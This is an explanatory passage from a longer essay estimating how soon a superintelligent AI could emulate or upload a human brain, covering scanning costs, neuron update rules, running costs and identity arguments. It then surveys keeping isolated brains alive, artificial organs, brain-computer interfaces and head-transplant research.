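They propose to get round this by studying small animals to learn how to predict what a neuron does from its shape, connections and molecules. Researchers could then apply the method to a mouse or human brain scanned after death. Schons calls the approach speculative and surprisingly neglected. Better prediction algorithms would also reduce the number of recordings needed. A superintelligence might be very good at this kind of prediction, but it would need examples to learn from, and by 2025 hardly any animals had both a detailed brain map and extensive recordings.

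In another worm project, a team trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict what the worms' neurons would do next. The predictions held up for about 20 seconds at most. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the networks would need recordings from about 8,400 worms to reach roughly two minutes. That estimate applies to one method, which used no wiring diagram, and a better method might need far fewer.

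Researchers also don't know which details an emulation needs. Besides neurons and their connections, it might have to include glia, hormones, neuropeptides and the rules by which connections change as an animal learns. If Schons is right that hundreds of molecules might matter, a map of the wiring could be much less useful than its makers hoped. The cheapest way to find out which details matter is probably to build models of a fly or fish with and without each one, and compare them with the living animal.

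### The pace without superintelligence

Schons, who led the 2025 report, gives dates and costs for each stage.

| Brain | Emulation expected | Cost | If progress is slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or larval zebrafish | Within three to eight years | About $100 million | No figure given |
| Mouse | 2030s | About $1 billion | Ten years later, at ten times the cost |
| Human | Late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars | 20 to 50 years later, at ten times the cost |

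He calls the mouse and human figures optimistic, and they depend on success with a smaller brain first. His range for a human therefore runs from the late 2040s almost to the end of the century. The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, also estimates that emulating a fly or zebrafish brain is three to eight years away and a human brain a few decades away. One of its scientists helped write the 2025 report, so its estimate isn't independent support.

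*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* says that much of the fly neuroscience community thought a fly upload was probably decades away. Part of the disagreement is over what "upload" means. The critique requires an uploaded fly to do everything the original animal could do, while Schons is forecasting an accurate model of a fly in general.

Schons has considered whether AI makes his dates too cautious. He expects it to speed up some steps enormously, but doubts that the gains will multiply across dozens of sequential steps, many of them limited by chemistry or by skills that people learn only in the lab. He doesn't estimate what a superintelligence could do. His dates also don't apply to uploading, because he expects the first human emulation to combine data from many individuals and so lack any particular person's memories or personality. He regards copying a specific person as a further, more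 speculative step.

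## How long would it take a superintelligent AI to upload a person?

*Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition?*, a 2026 LessWrong essay, estimates that it would take about six months if nearly everything goes right, and more realistically over a year. The essay, which is also the source of the 16,000 microscopes figure, seems to offer the most detailed public estimate. PulseAugur, a news aggregator, lists the author only as djbinder, possibly the Binder who calculated how fast an automated economy could grow.

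djbinder calls this informal essay a memo and used Claude extensively for the calculations and the writing. Claude also wrote the appendices, which contain several mistakes. But the essay breaks the job into steps and gives a number for each, so readers can check the numbers and change any that look wrong.

### From a brain to a wiring map

The method destroys the brain, so it begins with a volunteer who has just died or is willing to die. Technicians fill the brain with chemicals that lock its molecules in place. This step already works fairly well in animals. Ámbito's *¿Es posible transferir la mente humana a una computadora para siempre?* describes research from 2015 that preserved the fine structure of rabbit and pig brains by fixing them with aldehydes and then storing them cold. A brain preserved this way can't work again, but it can be stored, so someone who died a few years before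 uploading was ready might still be uploaded. Nobody knows whether the treatment preserves every molecule that an emulation would need.

Next, technicians cut the brain into about 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre. They use the gel from expansion microscopy to swell each block to at least 16 times its width, then stain it with glowing antibodies that stick to particular proteins. Electron microscopes show shapes just as finely without swelling, but they can't distinguish between receptor proteins, which help determine what a connection does.

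Imaging takes much more equipment than the chemistry. The best current version of the swelling method imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours. At that rate, a microscope running all year would cover about 1.3 cubic millimetres, and a human brain would take

1,200,000 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 900,000 scope-years

where a scope-year is the imaging that one microscope completes in a year of continuous work. Another kind of light microscope collects data 56 times faster, which would reduce the total to about 16,000.

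The faster microscopes don't yet have enough resolution to map connections between neurons. djbinder assumes that somebody can combine their speed with the tissue preparation used in the sharper method. A superintelligence probably could, but if the combination lost half the speed, the scan would need 32,000 scope-years. Staining could add more time, because each imaging pass shows four to six proteins. An emulation that needed 20 proteins would take about four passes, which would quadruple the imaging.

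djbinder estimates that scanning a human brain with electron microscopes would take about 190,000 microscope-years. He writes that 20 microscopes "took" roughly four years to scan a mouse brain, then multiplies by 2,400 for the larger human brain. But nobody has scanned a whole mouse brain, and djbinder notes in the same essay that no mouse connectome exists. The four-year figure is probably a version of the Wellcome Trust's projection, which Schons reports as about five years. The resulting 80 microscope-years for a mouse brain is still roughly right. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, a mouse brain contains about 5 × 10¹⁷ points, and a microscope that records 200 million points a second would need 79 years to scan it. At 100 million a second, the slow end of the range in the essay, it would need twice as long.

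The other mistakes matter less. The main text gives the cost of a microscope as $175,000 to $250,000, while the appendix gives $50,000 to $100,000, mainly because it counts only parts bought in bulk. The total for 16,000 microscopes could therefore be anywhere from about $1 billion to $4 billion, which affects the budget more than the date. The appendix also says that a one-millimetre block expanded 16 times would be 16 centimetres across, but it would be 1.6 centimetres. With the right figure, the gel in preparation at any moment would fill about 27 litres instead of 27 cubic metres. Finally, the appendix gives the imaging time for a block as 6.5 hours, which is the time for a thousandth of a block. Even with the faster optics, a whole block would take nearly five days, although the total of 16,000 scope-years already accounts for that.

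AI would shorten the work of turning the images into a map more than any other step. People correcting the software's work on a sample of human cortex spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron, and at that pace a whole brain would take 300 billion hours. Good enough software would need no human corrections, and djbinder thinks the computing would cost a few million dollars at most. The raw images would fill about 10²¹ bytes, and the finished map of 170 trillion connections would fill about 2 × 10¹⁵ bytes.

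### The rules that a map leaves out

A perfect map of a brain would show it at only one moment. To simulate the brain, the AI would also need the rules by which neurons and their connections change over time.

Scientists already understand quite well how a neuron responds to a signal within a few thousandths of a second. But connections between neurons also grow stronger or weaker over minutes and hours, and over days and weeks the brain forms new ones and removes old ones. Slower changes involve more molecules and are less well understood. An emulation that reproduced only the fast responses might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't learn or form new memories.

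The slow rules are hard to discover because the microscopes destroy what they image. To see how a connection changes over a week, a researcher needs to look at it twice, and slicing allows only one look. It is a bit like working out the rules of chess from a million photographs, each of a different game, which may be possible, but watching one whole game would be far more useful.

Small errors in the rules could matter a lot. Common antidepressants change how people process emotion, and some sedatives stop them forming memories, though neither changes the brain's wiring much. By contrast, people can lose a large piece of brain tissue and still think and speak. djbinder therefore expects an emulation with slightly wrong rules to resemble the original person after long use of some drug. It could seem normal for its first hour and would still be recognisable, but its mood, personality and ability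 to learn would be different.

The proposed solution is a huge set of measurements. Each one records a neuron's type and state, the signals it received, and how it had changed some time later. Researchers would grow human neurons from stem cells, stimulate them, chemically preserve them and examine them. Each measurement would cost $30 to $100, plus equipment, so a million would cost around $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion.

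Nobody knows how many measurements the AI would need. The human brain has perhaps 100 to 1,000 types of neuron, so a million measurements would give at least 1,000 for each type. That might be plenty if each type follows its own rules. Researchers worked out one well-known learning rule, for one kind of connection, from a few hundred recordings. But if the rules also depend on which types of neuron are connected, or on hormones and sleep, even a hundred million measurements might be too few. Nobody has tried to find the complete rules for a single type.

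Money can buy more dishes of neurons, but the neurons still take one to three months to mature before an experiment can begin. Studying changes that take a month adds another month. A second batch designed to test the rules found in the first can't start until the first has finished.

One promising way for a superintelligence to avoid this wait is to simulate the chemistry of a connection molecule by molecule, which would show every moment instead of only the last. This now costs roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times more per measurement than growing a neuron. A superintelligence could reduce that cost by writing much better simulation software, but it couldn't do much about the cost of feeding cells. It would probably still need one batch of real neurons to check the results.

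Another possibility is to experiment on slices of living human brain tissue, as the Oxford researcher David Dalrymple suggested in a talk summarised in Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023). Surgeons sometimes have to remove such tissue, and its neurons are already mature. Amodei mentions an idea that might help even more, called a molecular ticker tape. This is a molecule inside each neuron that would record the neuron's activity as it happened. A microscope could read the tape after the brain was sliced, so a single scan would show activity over a period of time. Ticker tapes that could do this across a whole brain are still a proposal, and they would have to record changes in connections as well as firing.

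The AI would need to do most of this work only once, because people differ more in their wiring than in their update rules. But genes affect the rules. If the AI had derived the rules from molecular simulation, it could read the volunteer's genome and recalculate them. If it had relied on experiments, it might have to grow neurons from the volunteer's cells and wait several months again.

### Adding up the months

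| Stage | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| Find the update rules and check them | 3 months | 12 months |
| Scan a mouse, emulate it and compare its behaviour | 2 months | 4 months |
| Prepare, scan and reconstruct a human brain | 2 months | 4 months |
| Total | 7 months | 20 months |

These are djbinder's ranges for the period after superintelligence arrives. The shortest times add up to seven months, but the shortest total is given as six, presumably because the stages could overlap a little. The six-month case requires simulations that replace most experiments, success at the first attempt at every stage, and around $10 billion of equipment. djbinder is more cautious in the essay's opening summary than in the calculation, and writes that emulation could follow AI by several years but probably not by several months.

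Scanning a human brain in two months, with one month spent on preparation, would take 192,000 microscopes. With the same preparation time, a four-month scan would still take about 64,000. If a converted factory took six months to refit and then made 2,000 microscopes a month, as in the earlier example, and each went straight to work, the scan would finish at least 20 months after the order. Making the microscopes could therefore easily take longer than the neuroscience. A mouse brain wouldn't pose this problem, because about 80 of the faster microscopes could image it in a month.

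The table also leaves out most of what goes wrong in biology. The midpoints of its ranges add up to 13 or 14 months. The next table adds some fairly ordinary setbacks, assuming that another batch of neurons takes three months, another mouse takes two months, and a monkey takes six.

| What happens | Months added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Every stage takes the middle of its range | | 13.5 |
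| The rules need two more batches of neurons | 6 | 19.5 |
| Two mouse emulations fail | 4 | 23.5 |
| The team tests a monkey before a person | 6 | 29.5 |
| The first human scan misses something and a second volunteer is needed | 3 | 32.5 |

Even this unlucky project finishes in under three years. But a setback in one row of the table may also add work in others. If an emulated mouse forgot a maze that the real mouse had learned, the cause could be a wrong rule, a missing stain or a badly traced region, and finding out which might require studying more neurons as well as another mouse. Each such repeat would take about five months. Glial cells, the brain's supporting cells, could easily make one necessary. At the Foresight Institute workshop, the neuroscientist Renaud Jolivet complained that the other speakers had overlooked these cells, and that there were no good models of what they compute.

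A mistake with the human scan would do more harm than a three-month delay, because the first volunteer's brain would be gone. If the technicians had kept no spare tissue, they couldn't stain for the protein they had missed. That is a strong reason to spend longer on animals first.

### Why Amodei expects it to take longer

Amodei thinks uploading faces serious technological and social difficulties even with powerful AI, and that these probably put it outside his window of 5 to 10 years. He writes only two sentences about it and doesn't list the steps involved, so readers can only partly tell where he and djbinder disagree.

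The two estimates assume different kinds of AI. Amodei's powerful AI amounts to a very large number of very good scientists, while djbinder assumes that superintelligence removes every obstacle that isn't physical. Amodei also allows for society's objections, whereas djbinder's shorter estimate includes no time for dealing with regulators or finding someone who will agree to be scanned. The shorter estimate is also for a first success with unlimited priority and money, which Amodei may not have had in mind.

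Despite his doubts about uploading, Amodei expects AI to make most mental illness curable within the same 5 to 10 years. He also suspects that the details of how individual neurons communicate won't matter for most of the interesting questions about how the brain computes. These views are consistent because a treatment for depression can work without anyone knowing where a patient's memories are, while an upload needs the details of one particular brain.

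The update rules are the most likely technical reason for uploading to take ten years. But at three months per batch of neurons, that would mean 40 batches in a row, which seems like a lot for a superintelligence that chooses its experiments well. A ten-year timeline is more plausible if the important changes happen over months in a living animal, since ten one-year experiments in a row would fill the decade. So if society put up no resistance, a first upload within one to five years of superintelligence looks more likely than not, unless the brain holds a large surprise. There is very little evidence on whether it does, because nobody has yet made uploading work even in a worm.

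Some people think it could be quicker still. At the Foresight Institute workshop in 2023, a speaker from Nectome, an American brain-preservation company, discussed uploading a person within five years and claimed that scanning every connection in a human brain would take a year and cost less than $100 million. Even at the lowest price in djbinder's appendix, $100 million would buy parts for only 2,000 microscopes, an eighth of the number needed, so the claim relies on imaging becoming at least eight times faster again. Nectome's business depends on people believing that preserved brains will one day be useful.

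### Could the brain survive the scan?

Far more people would volunteer if the scan left them alive, but the prospects for such a scan are poor with any known method. Mapping connections requires a resolution of about 15 nanometres. The MRI scans of living brains that djbinder considers show details of about 100 micrometres, which is nearly 7,000 times coarser, and at finer resolutions the signal from each tiny volume is lost in noise. Microscopes that shine laser light into living tissue can show details of about one micrometre, but only to a depth of about a millimetre, because tissue scatters the light. A review described in Hi-News.ru's *Цифровая копия человеческого мозга* (2026) lists three main barriers to a digital copy, including that a living human brain can't be scanned in enough detail. Another barrier is keeping the copy up to date as the brain changes.

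A newer X-ray technique can image brain tissue without slicing it, but it works on dead tissue, and at its present speed it would take millions of years to image a human brain. Researchers can also use viruses to give each neuron its own DNA label and then read the connections by sequencing, which requires infecting a living brain and then dissecting it.

djbinder adds a more general argument, that no known channel could carry petabytes out of a living brain without damaging it. This is less convincing than it sounds. Two petabytes spread over a year is about 510 million bits a second, which a good home internet connection can manage. The raw images would indeed be far too much, but devices inside the brain could process what they saw and send out only the result. The hard part would be getting a sensor to every connection.

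Nanorobots could upload a brain while it is still alive. Chalmers describes one version, in which a tiny device attaches itself to a neuron, learns to imitate it and then replaces it, sending the processing by radio to a computer outside. Other devices do the same until none of the original neurons remain. Because the devices would monitor living neurons for as long as necessary, they could record the same connection before and after it changed, and so learn the update rules that can't be observed in a sliced brain.

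Replacing one neuron a second would take 2,700 years, so finishing within a year would mean replacing about 2,700 every second. Heat is a worse problem than speed. The brain runs on about 20 watts. If it could tolerate two more, each of 86 billion devices would have about 23 trillionths of a watt, enough for roughly two calculations a second at the efficiency of a current AI chip. A realistic model of one neuron needs more than three million a second. The computing would therefore have to happen outside the head, with billions of signals crossing the skull every second in both directions. This method breaks no law of physics, but it relies on molecular machinery that nobody knows how to build, so it could take decades longer than slicing.

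Chalmers suggests that a superintelligence might reconstruct someone without using the brain itself, from videos, writings, medical scans and friends' memories. However, everything a person says in 50 years comes to perhaps three billion bits, millions of times less than the wiring map contains. A superintelligence could certainly build a convincing imitation from that, but like the model trained on a diary, it would have to invent the memories that nobody had recorded.

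### What an upload would cost to run

A simple program would update every connection in the brain 10,000 times a second, whether or not a signal had reached it. djbinder calculates that this would take 400,000 to a million H100s, AI chips that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second, so a better program would update a connection only when a signal reached it. That would reduce the computation so much that memory would become the limit, because the chips have to hold the state of all 170 trillion connections at once. The estimate is then 10,000 to 40,000 H100s for one person, at $20,000 to $80,000 an hour.

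Only the top of that range keeps every connection. The lower figures hold only if the program can delete many of the weakest connections, perhaps half or more. Nobody has shown that a brain model would behave the same afterwards, so 40,000 is the safer figure for someone who wants to survive the process.

The emulation would run at roughly human speed, or up to about five times faster. All the chips have to exchange signals after every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, and at ten times human speed they wouldn't finish their calculations before the next exchange was due. The AI that made the first uploaded people might think hundreds of times faster than they would.

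At the middle figure of 20,000 chips, running one upload would cost about $350 million a year. The essay forecasts that the world will have the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026, enough to run 2,000 uploads if they were used for nothing else. A superintelligence would presumably design much better hardware. But even if the cost halved every year, it would take about 13 years to fall to $50,000 a year, so affordable uploads could easily come a decade after the first one.

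An approach that needs less computing power would be to train a smaller AI model to imitate the emulation. djbinder guesses that this could work for predicting the next few seconds of someone's behaviour, but is much less confident that it could predict how their beliefs and memories would develop over years. The smaller model might also only simulate the person rather than emulate them.

### How would anyone know it had worked?

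Researchers have no agreed tests for brain emulations, even those of animals. Zanichelli and colleagues want strict tests that measure more than lifelike behaviour, like the tests suggested earlier for fly models. They deliberately do not address whether an emulation would preserve someone's personality.

Some of the practice could be very fast. Randall Koene, who works on brain emulation, told the Foresight Institute workshop that small errors can build up across a model, and recommended starting with simulated brains. Researchers would build an artificial network, simulate an imperfect scan of it, and try to work out from the scan what the network did. They could check the result against the original, and they wouldn't have to wait for living cells. A superintelligence could do this thousands of times before anyone sliced a mouse brain. It would learn a lot about reconstruction, but nothing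 about any biology the artificial network left out.

Recognition by friends and family would be a weak test of a person's upload, because an AI clever enough to upload somebody could also imitate them well enough to fool their family. A better test would use something only the volunteer knows. Before the scan, the volunteer could shuffle a pack of cards alone, learn the order over several weeks, and leave a sealed copy with a lawyer. There are about 10⁶⁸ possible orders, so if the emulation got it right, the information must have come from the brain.

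Remembering the cards would show that the scan had captured old memories, but not that the update rules were right, because those affect how the emulation changes afterwards. To test the rules, researchers would have to teach the emulation new things and watch its mood and habits over a long period. A simulated year at five times human speed would take about ten weeks. Even then, they couldn't compare the emulation with the original, who would no longer exist. They could spot a collapse into confusion or despair, but they couldn't tell whether the volunteer would have become slightly more patient or stayed married.

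No test of behaviour would settle whether the emulation was conscious, since nobody has an instrument that detects consciousness.

### Would it be the same person?

Chalmers makes the best-known case that someone could survive uploading. He imagines surgeons replacing a brain bit by bit with electronic parts that each do exactly what the old part did. The person would behave normally throughout. If consciousness disappeared, it would have to do so either suddenly or gradually. A sudden loss would mean that replacing one neuron could end a full mental life, which is hard to believe. A gradual loss would mean that people missing half their experience would sincerely insist that nothing had changed, which is not much easier to believe. Chalmers concludes that consciousness would most likely remain.

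He argues similarly about identity. Suppose surgeons replace 1% of the brain of a man called Dave with electronic parts each month. After one month he is surely still Dave, and no later replacement seems different enough to kill him, so he should still be Dave after a hundred months. If so, it is hard to see why replacing the whole brain in an hour, or all at once, should be different. The argument assumes that the electronic parts are perfect substitutes, which those in the first uploads almost certainly wouldn't be.

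The main objection starts from a scan that leaves the original person, Dave, unharmed. There would then be two of them, and the one with the body would naturally say that he was Dave and the other was a copy. If the upload isn't Dave while the body lives, it seems strange that destroying the body would turn the upload into him. Chalmers's preferred reply is that Dave might survive as both, much as one river can divide into two. He leans towards thinking that destructive uploading is survival, but he isn't sure, and says he would hesitate before doing it.

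Other philosophers are divided. In a 2009 survey of 931 of them, 38% leaned towards thinking that a person would survive if a machine destroyed them and built an exact duplicate elsewhere, while 31% leaned towards thinking the person would die. When Chalmers and his colleague David Bourget repeated the survey in 2020, they added a question on uploading, and about 54% leaned towards death and 27% towards survival.

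Chalmers would be happy to be uploaded gradually, which he considers the safest method, but it is also the method that needs nanorobots. Anyone who shares his doubts might therefore see the first successful upload two or three years after superintelligence and decide to wait much longer for a method they trust.

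## Could a human brain be given a machine body or a new biological one?

People who don't trust uploading could keep their living brains and replace everything else. Both kinds of replacement require keeping the brain alive without a biological body. An hour or so might be enough for a transplant into a new biological body, but a machine body would have to sustain the brain for the rest of the person's life.

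### What a brain takes from its body

An adult brain receives roughly 750 millilitres of blood a minute. If the flow stops abruptly, consciousness and measurable electrical activity disappear within 30 seconds, according to *Circulatory Arrest, Brain Arrest and Death Determination*. At body temperature, lasting damage begins within minutes. Medicine can at least partly replace most of what the body provides to the brain.

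| What the body supplies | Present substitute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen and blood flow | Artificial heart, or a machine that pumps and oxygenates blood | Clots, bleeding and infection |
| Glucose and other nutrients | Feeding through a vein, which some people live on for decades | Infection and liver damage |
| Waste removal | Dialysis for the kidneys' share, filters for part of the liver's | No machine does all of a liver's work |
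| Hormones | Tablets, injections and pumps | Doses match the body's needs only roughly |
| Immune defence and new blood cells | Transfusions, antibodies and antibiotics | Nothing fully replaces living bone marrow |
| Steady temperature | Heat exchanger | Very little |

Some intensive care patients have stayed awake for weeks while one machine oxygenated their blood, another cleaned it and a drip fed them. A brain evidently doesn't need natural lungs or kidneys to oxygenate and clean its blood. But those patients still had their own livers, glands and bone marrow, which are much harder to replace.

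### Brains on machines

In the 1960s Robert White, a neurosurgeon in Cleveland, removed monkeys' brains and kept them alive for hours with blood from a machine or another monkey. Experiments of this kind on monkeys and dogs generally produced only very weak brain activity, according to *Maintenance of pig brain function under extracorporeal pulsatile circulatory control (EPCC)* (Shariff, Dobariya and colleagues, 2023).

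The best-known recent experiment used pigs' brains from slaughterhouses. *Restoration of brain circulation and cellular functions hours postmortem* (Vrselja, Daniele and colleagues, 2019) describes a system called BrainEx, which *Evaluating the translational value of postmortem brain reperfusion technology* likens to a blood-oxygenating machine combined with a dialysis machine. Four hours after each pig died, the researchers connected its brain's arteries to a pump that imitated a heartbeat. They replaced the blood with a cell-free liquid containing haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, and drugs to protect the neurons and suppress their activity. They warmed the brain to 37 °C and ran the pump for six hours. The team used about 300 brains, mostly to develop the method, and treated 32 in the final study. For comparison, they pumped a simpler solution through some brains and left others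 untreated.

In the treated brains, the liquid reached the smallest vessels, and the vessels widened in response to a drug that normally widens them. The brains consumed oxygen and glucose, and their immune cells reacted to a bacterial toxin. Individual neurons could still fire in slices of the hippocampus, which is important for memory, after the researchers washed out the drugs. Brains that received the simpler solution swelled and fell apart. But electrodes on the surface of the treated brains never detected coordinated activity, so there was no sign of consciousness.

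It is hard to know why. The drugs may have suppressed the activity, or four hours without oxygen may have destroyed the brain's ability to produce it. The researchers weren't trying to wake the brains, and they kept anaesthetics ready in case a signal appeared. They stopped after six hours because the comparison brains had become too damaged to take any more liquid, not because BrainEx had reached its limit. But Vrselja and colleagues couldn't rule out that cells in the treated brains would have died days later.

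Shariff and colleagues avoided the long gap without oxygen. In two anaesthetised pigs, they separated the head's blood supply from the rest of the body's and maintained it for five hours with a computer-controlled pump that copied each animal's pulse. Brain activity hardly changed. The sample was tiny, and the brains were still inside the pigs' heads with the nerves attached. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that a machine can take over the blood supply of a working brain without disturbing it much.

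The composition of the blood matters too. *Liver protects neuron viability and electrocortical activity in post-cardiac arrest brain injury* describes an experiment in which researchers in China pumped blood through the isolated brains of 27 pigs, some with a liver connected to the same circuit. The liver helped neurons survive and improved the brain's electrical activity. A machine body would therefore need to reproduce the liver's protective effects, and researchers have not fully identified what produces them.

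By 2026 Bexorg, a company Vrselja co-founded, was connecting donated human brains to similar equipment. It uses an anaesthetic to stop their electrical activity, according to Polytechnique Insights, and the student newspaper Felix (2026) reports that it slices the brains after 24 hours. Nobody has publicly reported keeping an isolated human brain awake, even for a minute. Most researchers would consider trying this cruel, so the lack of results doesn't show that it would be especially difficult.

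### Replacing the organs

The heart is probably the vital organ that engineers are closest to replacing. The BiVACOR artificial heart has a single moving part, a spinning disc held in place by magnets. Five Americans received one in 2024 while they waited for transplants. An Australian man received one that November and became the first patient to leave hospital with it. He lived on it for more than 100 days before he received a donor heart. Pumps that assist a failing heart without replacing it have been in use for longer. In a large American trial of one modern pump, 58% of patients were alive after five years.

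Lungs are further behind. In January 2026, surgeons in Chicago reported keeping a man alive for 48 hours after removing both his lungs, using an artificial lung outside his body until they could give him a transplant. Dialysis can do the work of kidneys for decades, but it does so poorly, and many patients die much sooner.

*Replacement as an aging intervention* (Lore, Poganik and colleagues, 2025) describes machines that filter toxins from the blood of people with liver failure. Filtering doesn't replace the liver's other functions, which include making most of the proteins in blood plasma, storing sugar and processing hormones. A machine body could instead include a living liver in a heated box. In late 2023, surgeons in Philadelphia pumped a brain-dead person's blood through a gene-edited pig liver outside the body for three days.

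Pig organs might also replace human ones. Lore and colleagues report that transplanted pig hearts have kept baboons alive for up to 195 days, and that monkeys with pig kidneys have survived for up to two years. An American man, Tim Andrews, lived with a pig kidney for 271 days before surgeons removed it in October 2025.

Even if every organ had a decent substitute, combining them would be dangerous. Suppose a machine body has ten essential parts, and each has a 5% chance of failing fatally in any year. The person's chance of surviving one year is 0.95 to the power of 10, or about 60%, and their chance of surviving ten years is less than 1%. To give the person an even chance of living another fifty years, each part's yearly risk would have to be about one in 700. Backup parts, such as a second pump, would help a lot, and a machine body has room for them.

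Superintelligence could quickly design better parts and backups, and engineers can test a bearing's durability in weeks by running it fast. Testing for clots and infections is harder to speed up, because they develop at their natural rate in living blood.

### Connecting a brain to a machine

Each optic nerve has about a million fibres, and so does the main pathway for voluntary movement on each side of the spinal cord. Elon Musk's company Neuralink makes a brain-computer interface with 1,024 electrodes. The engineer Ken Shepard has built a chip with 65,000, as Nautilus reports, but it can record from only about 1,000 at a time.

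In 2011, two neuroscientists found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. Going from a thousand channels to a million takes ten doublings, or about 70 years at that pace. If a superintelligence could double the number every year, the same increase would take ten years.

But counting fibres probably exaggerates the problem. An implant for deafness uses around 20 electrodes to replace the input to some 30,000 nerve fibres, and most adults who receive one after losing their hearing can follow speech again. Movement may need even less detail, because a robot can balance and place its own feet if the brain tells it where to go. Recent trials have achieved a surprising amount with few electrodes.

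| Ability | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | 21 people in Neuralink's trials by January 2026 | Paralysed people operate computers by thought |
| Movement | One paralysed man in San Francisco, 2025 | He moved objects with a robotic arm over seven months |
| Speech | One man with motor neurone disease in California, 2025 | A computer voiced his attempted speech almost instantly, and listeners understood about 60% of the words |
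| Speech | Four people in a study led from Stanford, 2025 | A computer decoded sentences they only imagined saying, with up to 74% accuracy |
| Sight | 38 people in Europe with damaged retinas, 2025 | Of the 32 tested after a year, 26 could read noticeably smaller letters |

The retinal implant in the last row has only 378 pixels. A camera in a pair of glasses projects an image onto it, and it stimulates the cells that survive behind the damaged part of the retina. Users see blurry black and white shapes, and reading takes practice. The implant also needs a living retina and an optic nerve, which a bare brain in a machine wouldn't have, so scientists would have to send images straight into the brain's visual areas. Volunteers who have tried this see scattered points of light, and with a few dozen electrodes some can recognise simple letters.

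Touch is harder to restore than movement, because the electrodes have to produce a usable sensation. Nautilus describes a paralysed man in Pittsburgh whose robotic hand sent signals to the touch area of his brain. With the sensation switched on, he could pick up and move objects about twice as fast. But he had feeling only in parts of the hand, while a whole body sends signals continuously from its skin, muscles and joints.

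The sense of body position may matter most. In 1971 Ian Waterman, a 19-year-old English butcher, had an illness that destroyed nearly all the nerve fibres carrying touch and position signals from below his neck. His muscles still worked, but at first he couldn't sit up. He spent more than a year learning to walk by watching his legs, and if the lights went out he fell over. Someone with a perfect robot body and no feeling in it might start out much as he did, though the robot body could keep itself from falling.

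Implants also have to last. Brain tissue forms a scar around stiff electrodes, and the signals often weaken over months or years. In Neuralink's first patient, most of the electrode threads pulled out of position within weeks, although better software recovered much of the performance. Other implants have worked for years. Nathan Copeland, who received his in Pittsburgh in 2015, was still using them ten years later. In 14 people with similar implants, only about a third of the electrodes picked up signals from individual neurons, but that share fell slowly.

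For a machine body, pumps, robot limbs, wireless links and balance are mostly engineering problems, but electrodes that never cause scarring, signals that feel like those from a natural limb and a complete substitute for bone marrow require advances in biology. Keeping the patient's whole head could postpone some of these problems. The eyes, ears, tongue and face would keep working through their own nerves, and the patient could mouth words for a computer to speak aloud. This would fall short of a full cyborg body, but it would probably arrive years earlier.

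### Moving a head to another body

Surgeons who have tried to give an animal a new body have nearly always moved the whole head, because taking the brain out would cut the nerves for sight, hearing, smell, taste and the face. In 2023, surgeons in New York transplanted part of a face and a whole eye onto a man named Aaron James. More than a year later the eye was healthy and had a good blood supply, but he couldn't see with it.

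In March 1970, White's team became the first to attach the head of one monkey to the body of another, using rhesus monkeys. When the head woke, it followed people with its eyes, chewed food and tried to bite. It couldn't move the body, because White hadn't tried to rejoin the spinal cord. His published paper reports survival of up to 36 hours in these experiments, though later accounts often give eight or nine days.

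The time available for such an operation depends on how long the brain can go without blood. Cooling the brain by 10 °C slightly more than halves its need for oxygen, so if it can safely go without blood for five minutes at 37 °C, it might last about 25 minutes at 17 °C. Surgeons who stop the circulation to repair the main artery above the heart work at around that temperature and try to finish in about half an hour. Sergio Canavero, an Italian neurosurgeon who published a plan for human head transplants in 2013, wanted to cool the brain further to allow about an hour. A pump could remove the time limit by supplying the head with blood throughout the operation, much as Shariff and colleagues did for five hours.

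Rejection would be more dangerous than in most transplants. The new body's immune system would attack the head, especially its skin, and surgeons could not take the graft out again. Face transplants give some idea of the risk. A review of 50 found that 85% of the faces were still in place after five years and 74% after ten. The drugs that prevent rejection also make infections and cancers more likely. A body grown from the patient's own cells would avoid nearly all of these problems.

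### Rejoining the spinal cord

Without a working spinal connection, a head transplant leaves the patient paralysed from the neck down and probably on a ventilator. Canavero proposed to cut both spinal cords with an extremely sharp blade, press the ends together and apply polyethylene glycol, a chemical that can make broken cell membranes fuse. He would then keep the patient in a coma for several weeks, using electrical stimulation to help the nerves reconnect. He thought that even 10 to 20% of the fibres might be enough for walking. Some people and animals walk again after injuries that spare only a small part of the cord, which lends some support to his estimate.

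The Chinese surgeon Xiaoping Ren, who worked with Canavero, practised on mice. By Ren's account, reported in Fortune magazine (Wieczner, 2015), he gave a black mouse a brown head, and it began to breathe after he removed the ventilator. The body twitched an hour later, and the mouse opened its eyes a few hours after that. None of this shows that the new head controlled the body. Breathing can continue if surgeons leave the lower brainstem attached to the body, and a severed spinal cord can make muscles twitch by itself.

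In 2016, a South Korean team working with Canavero reported that polyethylene glycol had helped a dog walk within three weeks, but they had cut only about 90% of its spinal cord. They also treated five rats with an improved version of the chemical, but a laboratory flood drowned four of them. Critics such as Jerry Silver, who studies spinal injury in Cleveland, objected that the experiments were too small and poorly controlled to show that the cords had fused. In 2017 Canavero announced that Ren's team had transplanted a human head from one corpse to another in 18 hours. The operation tested only the surgeons' technique. Canavero had promised to operate on a living patient by then but never did.

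Better evidence comes from researchers who aren't trying to transplant heads. In 2023, a Swiss and American team regrew nerve fibres across complete spinal injuries in mice and guided them to the region where they normally end, and the mice walked again. Earlier treatments that only got fibres across the injury hadn't restored walking, so the fibres evidently have to reach suitable targets. A superintelligence could help greatly by choosing the genes and chemical signals that guide each type of fibre.

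Results in people are more modest. In March 2025, Keio University in Tokyo reported on four patients with recent, severe injuries who had received young nerve cells grown from stem cells. Two regained some movement, and one of them could stand. The study had no comparison group, and some patients improve without treatment.

It might be easier to bypass the severed spinal cord than to repair it. In 2023, a team in Lausanne reported on Gert-Jan Oskam, a Dutchman paralysed in a cycling accident. Implants over his brain read his intention to move and sent signals to electrodes over his lower spinal cord. He could stand, climb stairs and walk with crutches. His injury had spared some nerve fibres, whereas a head transplant would cut them all. Still, the same kind of system could operate a new biological body long before anyone could regrow a whole cord, and it would use much of the technology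 that a machine body needs.

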